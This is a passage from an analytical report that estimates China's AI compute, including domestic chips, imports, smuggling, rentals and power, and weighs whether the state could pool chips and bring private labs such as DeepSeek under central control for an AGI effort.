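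Some of the extra money now going into Chinese chips is only raising their price. In September, Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than it had quoted less than two months earlier. The HBM shortage was the main reason. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, a dollar spent on B300s would buy 3.4 times as much computing as a dollar spent on 950DTs, and at $37,000 it would buy more than six times as much.

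Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and provides 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 per H100e. At that rate, the reported data-centre plan, which averages $59 billion a year, would buy about 750,000 H100e annually. That is most of Huawei's annual output, and under the plan's reported 80% rule on domestic technology, most of the money would have to go to Chinese suppliers. An effort on the scale of Apollo could afford 2.1 million H100e a year, more than twice what Huawei makes. Unless China also got chips from abroad, much of the money would go on higher prices.

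The state could probably achieve more by directing chipmakers than by spending. CXMT's three factories can process about 300,000 wafers a month in total, and SemiAnalysis expects the company to be using 30,000 of those for HBM by the end of 2026. Most of the rest go to ordinary memory, on which CXMT's gross margin is about 85%. A government that wanted AGI badly enough could make CXMT switch some of these wafers to HBM and give up the profit. But most of the company's HBM is still faulty, so using more wafers would also produce more scrap, and CXMT would need more stacking equipment.

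Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's likely output that year. Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, which is still far less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2028 but not much less than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If AGI takes a fixed amount of compute, China could get there on its own chips a few years after the United States, which would be little help to leaders who wanted to be first.

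### Imports, smuggling and rented machines

Legal imports could increase China's computing power faster than new factories could. Nvidia's H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory. The Institute for Progress estimates that a new US rule could allow exports to China of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in a year. This implies that China could make the equivalent of only about 250,000 H100s a year, far below Epoch's figure for Huawei alone. The difference may be partly because Epoch includes chips made with foreign memory.

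Sales of the H200 to China were still minimal in July 2026, partly because Beijing makes companies seek approval before importing even the chips that Washington allows. If China's leaders wanted AGI soon, they could drop this requirement immediately, though Washington could withdraw its permission just as quickly. A million H200s would give China more computing power than a year of Huawei's output.

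IDC's figures are hard to reconcile with such low sales. They show Nvidia shipping 678,000 chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei. IDC did not say which models these were or whether it had included smuggled chips. They would add about 100,000 H100e to China's stock if they were all H20s, a weak model that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and about 1.7 million if they were all B200s, which the United States bans from export to China.

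*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most careful estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the trade from both ends. On the export side, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% came from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

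Epoch then reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and scaled up the remainder to include undetected smuggling. The result depends mostly on the scaling. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a middle guess of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion. This gives a median of 530,000.

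On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by each seller's likely sales and got about 700,000. Some of the same cases were used in both estimates, so the two results support each other less than they appear to. Trade statistics are more independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

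Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which US rules generally allow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and that about 9 million of these are available to rent, several times as much as China has at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to know how China uses rented computers, Washington needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. A Chinese company can reasonably take the risk of training a model on them, but a state AGI programme would be doing its most sensitive work on computers that a foreign government could cut off at any time.

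### China's stock and its share of the world's

These sources allow a rough estimate of how much computing power China will have at the end of 2026.

| Source of chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, to the end of 2025 | 1.2 million | Implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei, 2026 | 0.88 million | Epoch AI |
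| Other Chinese chips, 2026 | 0.1–0.4 million | Guess from IDC's sales figures |
| Nvidia chips reaching China, 2026 | 0.1–1.5 million | Guess, since IDC names no models |

If the two guesses are 0.2 million and 0.4 million, the total is about 3.3 million H100e. The true figure could reasonably be between 2.5 million and 5.5 million.

The first row fits China's own statistics fairly well. China reported 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, and IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year, about what a million H100s can deliver (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, measured here at 16-bit precision. Two earlier estimates in ChinaTalk were 2.7 million H100e, based on the supply of chips, including rented ones, and 2.8 million, based on the amount of work China's AI companies do. The analyst who made the second estimate admitted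 that it involved a good deal of guesswork.

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Quarterly sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. China's share would then be 6% or 7%, with a likely range of 5% to 11%. *AI 2027* put China's share slightly above that range, at 12% in mid-2026. Epoch itself estimated in October, using customs records, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

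### Electricity

China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States. Over four fifths of this was wind and solar power, which run at full output only part of the time. Even so, the new plants can generate several times as much electricity as all of China's data centres use. Data centres consume about 1% of the country's electricity, compared with more than 4% in the United States.

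China is on course to nearly double its data-centre capacity within five years, according to the Taipei Times (2026), with much of the construction in the thinly populated west, where electricity is cheaper. The state has shown with its west-to-east power lines that it can build a grid quickly. American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Power plants that opened in the United States in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier. Some AI companies have avoided the wait by installing gas turbines next to their data centres. Power shortages have slowed American construction, but the United States still has most of the world's AI chips.

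Abundant power lets China use chips that Americans would consider wasteful. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly three times what Nvidia's current systems need. Epoch expects a building there that will use Ascend 950s to open in early 2028, and projects that it will need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. But at Horinger's present rate, all of Huawei's output for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, which China can easily supply.

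Cheap electricity does little to offset the high price of the chips. At five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one H100e at Horinger for a year costs about $920, not counting cooling. Four years of electricity would cost about 5% of the $79,000 Huawei spent to install each H100e.

Electricity cannot make up for missing chips. To match Nvidia's output for 2026, Huawei would need to make about 39 million Ascend chips, 26 times as many as it makes now, and they would draw about 48 gigawatts. China could probably supply that much power within a year or two. A cluster of many weak chips also has more connections to maintain and more parts that can break, and its processors spend more time waiting for data.

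DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia already has this problem. The site is to have about one gigawatt of power and could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But its 160,000 planned chips amount to only about 80,000 H100e, and when they are installed depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

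### Whether export controls will keep binding

Supporters of export controls expect China's shortage of chips to last for years. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. It argues that American chip sales would add to China's total without displacing Huawei's chips, because China can't make enough to meet its own demand and Beijing will reserve part of the market for domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026.

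Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls forced his company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. Huawei's shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks also sold more. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026).

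Epoch describes one way the controls could help Huawei in the long run. Laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Ascends, and they find faults in Huawei's software as they work. Huawei can then fix the faults, and the improved software attracts more users.

Both sides could be right over different periods. The controls could leave China short of computing power for the rest of this decade but help it build a chip industry that needs few imports in the next decade. Not all of that industry's growth is due to the controls, since China set up its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. If Beijing blocks Nvidia's H200 chips even when Washington allows their export, lifting the controls would do little to keep China dependent on Nvidia.

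Huawei's output in 2027 will test these arguments better than its market share, which rises whenever Nvidia sells less. The stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then, so Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM, slower memory and whatever it can smuggle. If CXMT's yields stay near 30% and Huawei's output stalls or falls, the controls are still binding. If yields approach SK hynix's 70% and Huawei makes well over a million H100e without smuggled parts, Epoch's forecast for 2028 will have been much too low, and the critics' case will look much stronger.

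Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch. If they began to train their best models on Huawei's Ascend chips while Nvidia's H200s were freely available, that would show that Huawei had overcome other problems besides its shortage of memory.

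## Pooling the country's computing power in one project

The quickest way for China's leaders to get a much larger training run would be to pool chips already in the country in one project, which would avoid the wait for new ones. China will probably have about 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2026, but they belong to many companies, telecoms operators and local governments.

### Where the chips are

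ChinaTalk counted the computing power available to China at about the start of 2026, including machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | H100e | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | Nvidia A100, A800, H800 and H20, and a few AMD chips |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | Mostly Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | Huawei Ascends (about 700,000 H100e) and chips from nine other companies |
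| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Mostly newer Nvidia chips, many of them in Southeast Asia |

The Chinese state could not seize the rented machines, which make up more than a third of the total and include some of the best chips. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asian data centres. Beijing could order the companies to use their rental contracts for a state project, but Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* reports that the United States has introduced new controls on remote access to advanced chips.

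Inside China, the chips are spread over many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100e, so a pool of one million H100e would need about twelve sites of that size. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* reports that the Chinese server maker Sugon completed a 100,000-card AI system in a single building in Zhengzhou in July 2026. But the number of cards is a poor guide to computing power. If Sugon's cards were no better than the average chip that its affiliate Hygon had sold by ChinaTalk's count, the system would equal only about 17,000 H100s.

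American companies have concentrated far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI's two data centres in Memphis had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, and one Amazon campus in Indiana had about 500,000 for Anthropic.

### Idle machines and the national network

China has been trying to connect its scattered data centres since February 2022, when the government launched a project called East Data, West Computing. The plan was to send data from the crowded east to be processed in western provinces, where electricity is cheap. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a network of eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres.

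Local governments built data centres faster than customers arrived to use them. TechRadar relays reports that officials and developers announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, and that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Hanso cites a Beijing trade association's finding that three western clusters used only 34% to 41% of their racks, against a national target of 60% for 2023. Many centres only stored data, which led analysts to call the project "Eastern Data Western Storage". In July 2025 the state planning agency was reviewing the whole sector, and the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on ways to sell the surplus, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025).

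The available figures do not establish that most of China's AI chips are idle. An unused rack may contain no chips. The lowest figure, a use rate below 5% in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), refers to the central processors of privately held servers, which are of little use for training large models. ChinaTalk says that about 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, but this is an assumption its analyst made to estimate the total, based partly on conversations.

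Demand has also grown since most of these reports. By the end of March 2026, Chinese users and companies were using 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as in early 2024, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Huawei was able to raise its prices sharply in the summer of 2026, so good AI chips were probably not idle in large numbers. The idle ones are more likely to be old, weak or badly connected, and would add little to an AGI project.

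The national network could still help the state to pool better machines. Its trial platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). But it can assign work to only 110,000 petaflops of computing power, equal to about 110,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 7% of the 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing that China reported for the end of 2025. The government's plan of November 2026 calls for clusters of more than 10,000 cards and for links of 400 or 800 gigabits per second between hubs. Officials aim to complete the main data infrastructure in 2029, but a single national grid will take decades, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

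Such a platform sends each customer's job to a data centre with room for it. That is much easier than training one model across all the centres, where every chip works on the same job and must repeatedly share its results with the others. The platform would be more immediately useful to an AGI programme as an inventory of chips to requisition or borrow.

### What a million H100e could train

Suppose the state gathered one million H100e, a little under a third of the country's stock, and used them for a single training run.

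- An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a million can perform 10²¹.
- At 40% utilisation, since chips often have to wait for data, the pool would perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.
- A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.
- 4 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ is about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, slightly more than the 4 × 10²⁶ that Berg and Ho give for Grok 3. The pooled run would use about seven times as much as Grok 4. The increase over known Chinese runs would be far greater. DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do as much arithmetic as H100s. The pool would provide 2.4 billion chip-hours, about 860 times as many, although Chinese companies have probably run larger jobs since then.

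No estimates exist for the closed models of 2026, so a fairer comparison has to extrapolate from past growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached about 4 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. If China used nearly a third of its chips to train one model, it could come close to the largest run that might be expected from a single American company at that time.

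### What the money could train

Berg and Ho estimate training compute from spending instead of chips. They imagine an American project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as Apollo, and then trains one model for 100 days. Their formula gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for that training run. The calculation below instead uses $59 billion a year, the average annual cost of China's reported data-centre plan.

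- Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the budget goes on hardware, which leaves $47 billion a year.
- They also assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Three years of purchases are then worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times the first year's, or $188 billion at first-year prices.
- Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The total is 4.1 × 10²¹, as much as 4.1 million H100s.
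- At 40% utilisation for 100 days, these chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations.
- Berg and Ho double the result because chips can do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers. This gives about 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

China could not buy that many chips with the money. At Horinger's cost per chip, it could buy about 2.25 million H100e in three years, which reduces the result to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If Huawei kept making about 900,000 H100e a year and half went to companies like ByteDance, the state project would have only about 1.35 million after three years, enough for a run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

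The calculation for the pool of existing chips left out the doubling from using 8-bit numbers. With that doubling, one million H100e would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Pooling would therefore give China, almost at once, a training run three quarters as large as the one it could get from three years of spending on new Huawei chips. If the trend continued, American companies would pass 10²⁸ FLOP during 2027, well before those three years were over.

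### What the sums leave out

Both calculations treat a million H100e as a million identical chips in one building. A real Chinese pool would contain chips of very different speeds. In the usual training method, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their results before the next step. If the shares are equal, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but chips also differ in memory and software. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* lists combining Nvidia's CUDA software with Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as one of the main hurdles even for an ordinary cloud service. According to Hanso, such mismatches have prevented western data centres from running some jobs sent from the east.

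A project would probably do better to use chips from one maker. Huawei's Ascends would be the obvious choice for a state that wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers. Huawei may make 880,000 H100e of them in 2026, which would bring the total in China to about 1.6 million H100e by the end of the year. But DeepSeek could not complete its R2 training run on Ascends, and a failure on a million H100e would be much more expensive. By ChinaTalk's count, China also has about 900,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, for which its engineers have better software. About a quarter of that capacity is in H20s, which have only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, and Nvidia would not repair any chips that were smuggled in.

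Distance between sites would also slow training. After each training step, the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per correction, that means sending 16 trillion bits. This would take 20 seconds over an 800-gigabit-per-second link between two sites. It would take more than four hours over one of the 1-gigabit-per-second private lines that Hanso describes, which cost about 160,000 yuan a month to rent. Engineers can compress the corrections, or let each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges results, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

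Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, thinks better networks can largely solve this. In an October article in the Party journal Qiushi, which Ginger River Review translated, he proposes joining the country's scattered computing power into "one immense supercomputer". He says that in tests, AI training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site. The result would be remarkable if it held for a dozen sites with a million chips, but Liu is campaigning for such a network and has reason to choose flattering tests. He also admits that if an ordinary network loses more than 1% of its data packets, efficiency falls almost to zero.

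The alternative is to move the chips to one place, as the state does in *AI 2027*. A million H100e would need about 2.1 gigawatts at Horinger's rate, which China could supply, but it would also need the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its first in Memphis in 122 days. The chips would be idle while they were packed, moved and reconnected, so the state would lose some of the speed that makes pooling attractive.

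Very large runs also break down more often. If each chip failed only once in ten years on average, a run on a million chips would still lose one about every five minutes. Matching a million H100s would take about 1.7 million Ascends, which would shorten the interval to three minutes. The software therefore has to save the run's progress constantly, replace failed chips with spares and continue without human help. American companies have learned to do this by enlarging their clusters in stages. A project that went straight from tens of thousands of chips to a million would have to learn it all at once.

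The 100 days in both sums cover only the final run. Researchers first need smaller experiments and trial runs to check that a method still works as the model grows. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A state could build a data centre faster, but it could do little to speed up experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. The project would probably need its chips for a year or more.

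During that time, other users would have to do without them. ChinaTalk estimates that China needed at least 431,000 H100e to run AI services for its users around the start of 2026. In the middle of its three scenarios, demand grows fivefold during the year, and services would need about 2.2 million H100e by the end of it. A project that took another million would use up nearly all the rest of the country's stock, leaving laboratories outside the project almost nothing for their own research. Some of the AI services run on machines abroad, which would ease the shortage a little.

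These problems are more likely to shrink the training run than to prevent it. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the pool would still provide 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Whether China would gain more than the United States

In 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power and bring its progress forward by about a year. Newer figures suggest a larger gain for a laboratory such as OpenAI, which used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, or about 11.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Giving OpenAI all of it would increase its computing power nearly sevenfold. The gain would be smaller for Google, the largest owner, which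 had about 4 million H100e in operation, including machines it rents out or uses for services like search. Pooling would less than triple that total.

The gain for China is harder to estimate because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does not divide Chinese chips by owner. As a rough guide, forecasters expect Chinese cloud providers to spend about $105 billion in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. If that figure includes ByteDance's possible $70 billion, the company could account for two thirds of the spending. However, it has bought or rented many of its chips abroad, and others bought most of the older chips in China. If ByteDance has between a quarter and a half of the chips inside the country, which is only a guess, pooling would give it two to four times as much computing power there.

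A smaller laboratory such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would gain much more from pooling than ByteDance. The gain would also be larger when measured against all the computing power that Chinese laboratories now use for training. ChinaTalk estimates that these laboratories, including some state and military ones, together use the equivalent of only about 128,000 dedicated H100s for training. That estimate depends on several guesses, but if it is roughly right, a pool of one million would be about eight times as large. American laboratories already devote a large share of their computing power to research. In 2025, OpenAI split its own about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. Pooling would therefore probably increase the size of the largest training run more in China than in the United States, but China would gain less relative to what its biggest company already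 owns.

China is limited more by its total computing power than by how widely its chips are spread. The government could concentrate them within a year or two if it accepted the disruption to other users, but it could do so only once, and the project could then grow only as fast as China made or imported new chips. China's whole stock at the end of 2026, including smuggled chips, will probably be smaller than the roughly 5 million H100e that Google had acquired by the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so again in 2026, it would have nearly 7 million H100e, about twice as many as the whole of China.

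Pooling computing power would therefore help China most if one very large training run were enough to reach AGI, and much less if AGI took years of experiments.

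## Bringing the private laboratories under state control

A state that had gathered a million chips would still need people who know how to train a large model on them. In China, most of these people work for private companies. The scenario's fourth premise is that the companies' laboratories would accept central direction and keep doing good work under it. There is much better evidence for the first part of this premise than for the second.

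### Guidance, Party committees and golden shares

The government mostly steers AI companies with offers they could decline. According to Yu, procurement rules guarantee Huawei and other chip designers a minimum customer base. The government also informally advises state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. By the end of July 2026, seven ministries had announced an open competition for 24 technical tasks in fields such as AI, humanoid robots and computing power, according to *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (민, 2026).

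Johnson thinks these offers bind companies more tightly than they appear to. When China passed its Private Economy Promotion Law in April 2025, state media named DeepSeek as the kind of company that could receive strategic financing. Johnson expects companies that accept this financing to share data and fit their research to the state's priorities in return. That is plausible for companies that are short of money, but less so for DeepSeek, which no longer is.

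Party committees give officials closer contact with a company's managers. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organise at work, and the big technology companies all have a committee. In April 2018 regulators closed a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He was responding to the closure, so the case is weak evidence of what a committee can achieve by itself. A committee probably helps officials most by keeping them informed about what the company is doing.

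A "golden share" goes further, giving the state a board seat or a veto in return for a small stake, often 1%. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The subsidiary runs news and video apps, and the state was mainly interested in what people could read and watch on them. The same arrangement at an AI laboratory would let an official see its training plans, but the other two directors could outvote any attempt to change them.

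### State money in DeepSeek and its rivals

State investors now own part of DeepSeek, but they don't control it. The company first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of this, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) links Liang's decision to lead the round with his control of the company.

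DeepSeek's second round, in the autumn, raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). Registration records listed in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show the state telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. World Journal puts the state's share of the money at more than a fifth, and BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts it at 27%. The new investors bought their shares through a partnership that holds about 17.3% of DeepSeek, so these estimates imply that the state holds between 3.5% and 4.7% of the company through it.

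Voting rights matter more than the amount invested for state control of DeepSeek. World Journal reports that most of the company's outside investors have no voting rights, had little room to negotiate terms and could see little information about the company. National-level funds are the exception. BGR puts the national AI fund's contribution at about $150 million, which would buy well under 1% of DeepSeek. Such a small stake with voting rights looks like a golden share, though the fund's exact rights are not public.

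Liang owns 67.4% of DeepSeek, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for a merger. If his votes match his shares, he could still approve or block a merger on his own.

The national fund is buying into other developers too. It was reportedly a major investor when Moonshot AI raised $3.5 billion in July, 민 writes. It also agreed to invest in the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou, TechNode reports in *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). In October an industry ministry official said that the fund had backed a number of good projects but gave no names or amounts, according to an article on the Chinese portal Sina.

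The fund is spreading its money over competing laboratories, as an investor in a sector would. A government preparing to merge them would have reason to buy larger stakes, or to give them orders instead of investing. In June the Trump administration was also reportedly discussing government stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026).

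### Licences, travel limits and foreign deals

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a government security assessment. This requirement delayed Baidu's ERNIE. Regulators can also open investigations once a product is on sale. In September 2026, the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded users' requests to Claude, an American model, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

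Earlier in 2026, Beijing began to restrict foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval for even a short trip, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The report's unnamed sources did not know whether the rule covered every family. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, and it now treats some private AI staff in much the same way.

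Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The clearest demonstration of the state's reach is that it made Meta give up Manus, a start-up registered in Singapore that makes AI agents. Manus's founders began in China and then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta bought it for over $2 billion in December 2025. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and the planning agency, the NDRC, then ordered the companies to undo the sale. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the agency's thinking, who told the Financial Times that the order was mainly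 a warning because reversing a completed deal was so hard. But by August Manus was separating from Meta, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that American investors now need Beijing's approval to put money into Moonshot, ByteDance or the model developer StepFun. It quotes the consultant Duncan Clark as concluding that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

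All these powers are effective at blocking actions. Officials have used them to delay a product, stop a sale and keep people from boarding a plane, but as far as is publicly known, they have not used them to tell a laboratory what to train.

### Merger and requisition

There is no public sign that the Chinese government has merged or requisitioned an AI laboratory, though it has merged companies it already owned. In 2015, for example, it combined the country's two main train manufacturers, which had been undercutting each other abroad, into a single company, CRRC.

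The Chinese government has also taken over private companies. In February 2018 the insurance regulator took control of Anbang, a private insurer that had bought the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York, while prosecutors charged its chairman with fraud. Officials ran the company for two years and moved its healthy parts into a new, state-backed insurer. This is the nearest precedent for seizing DeepSeek, but not a very close one. The regulator used powers that apply to insurers, and Anbang owned mostly property and shares, which keep their value under a new manager, whereas a laboratory's value is mostly in what its researchers know and are willing to try.

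Beijing could use its mobilisation law to requisition chips, but it could hardly obtain researchers that way. The recent cases of requisition come from the Covid epidemic. In February 2020, the city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of face masks bound for Chongqing, which also needed them. Higher authorities made Dali return the masks and punished the officials responsible. If provinces expected a national AI effort, they might be just as quick to hold on to data centres in their territory, and Beijing would have to overrule them.

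A milder arrangement than a merger seems more likely, at least at first. The companies could lend their best people to a joint laboratory and keep the rest of their business, much as Huawei's partners do in the lithography project. Chief executives would find this easier to accept, but they would also have a strong incentive to keep their best people and lend others instead.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

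The best test of whether Chinese technology companies obey the state came a few years before the AI boom. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest in history, raising about $34 billion. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. That summer the internet regulator ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York, and Didi later left the New York exchange. The government also ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, and New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people.

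None of the big companies openly resisted. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality, and Jack Ma eventually gave up control of Ant. If Beijing told the same companies to join an AGI programme, they would almost certainly agree.

The cost to investors was large but is hard to separate from other losses. Alibaba's shares lost about 80% of their value in the two years from October 2020, but over the same period American interest rates rose, Chinese cities went into lockdown and the US government threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Venture investment in China reached a record of about $131 billion in 2021, as investors moved from consumer apps to chips and other fields the government favoured, and did not fall until 2022.

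Deals that included foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. She attributes the decline to tension between the United States and China, which was growing well before the Ant affair, so the crackdown can explain only part of it.

State money has filled much of the gap, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Another crackdown might therefore reduce funding less than the last one did. But the leaders evidently thought the last one had done real damage. In 2022 they began promising technology companies support, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and Liang to a public meeting with entrepreneurs.

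The crackdown also involved orders that were easy to check. Anyone with a phone could see whether Didi was still in the app store, and an accountant could confirm that Alibaba had paid its fine. Nobody could tell whether a researcher assigned to a state project was saving his best idea for later or had run out of good ones. The crackdown is strong evidence that companies would join a programme, but very little evidence of how well they would work in it.

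### Whether the researchers would stay

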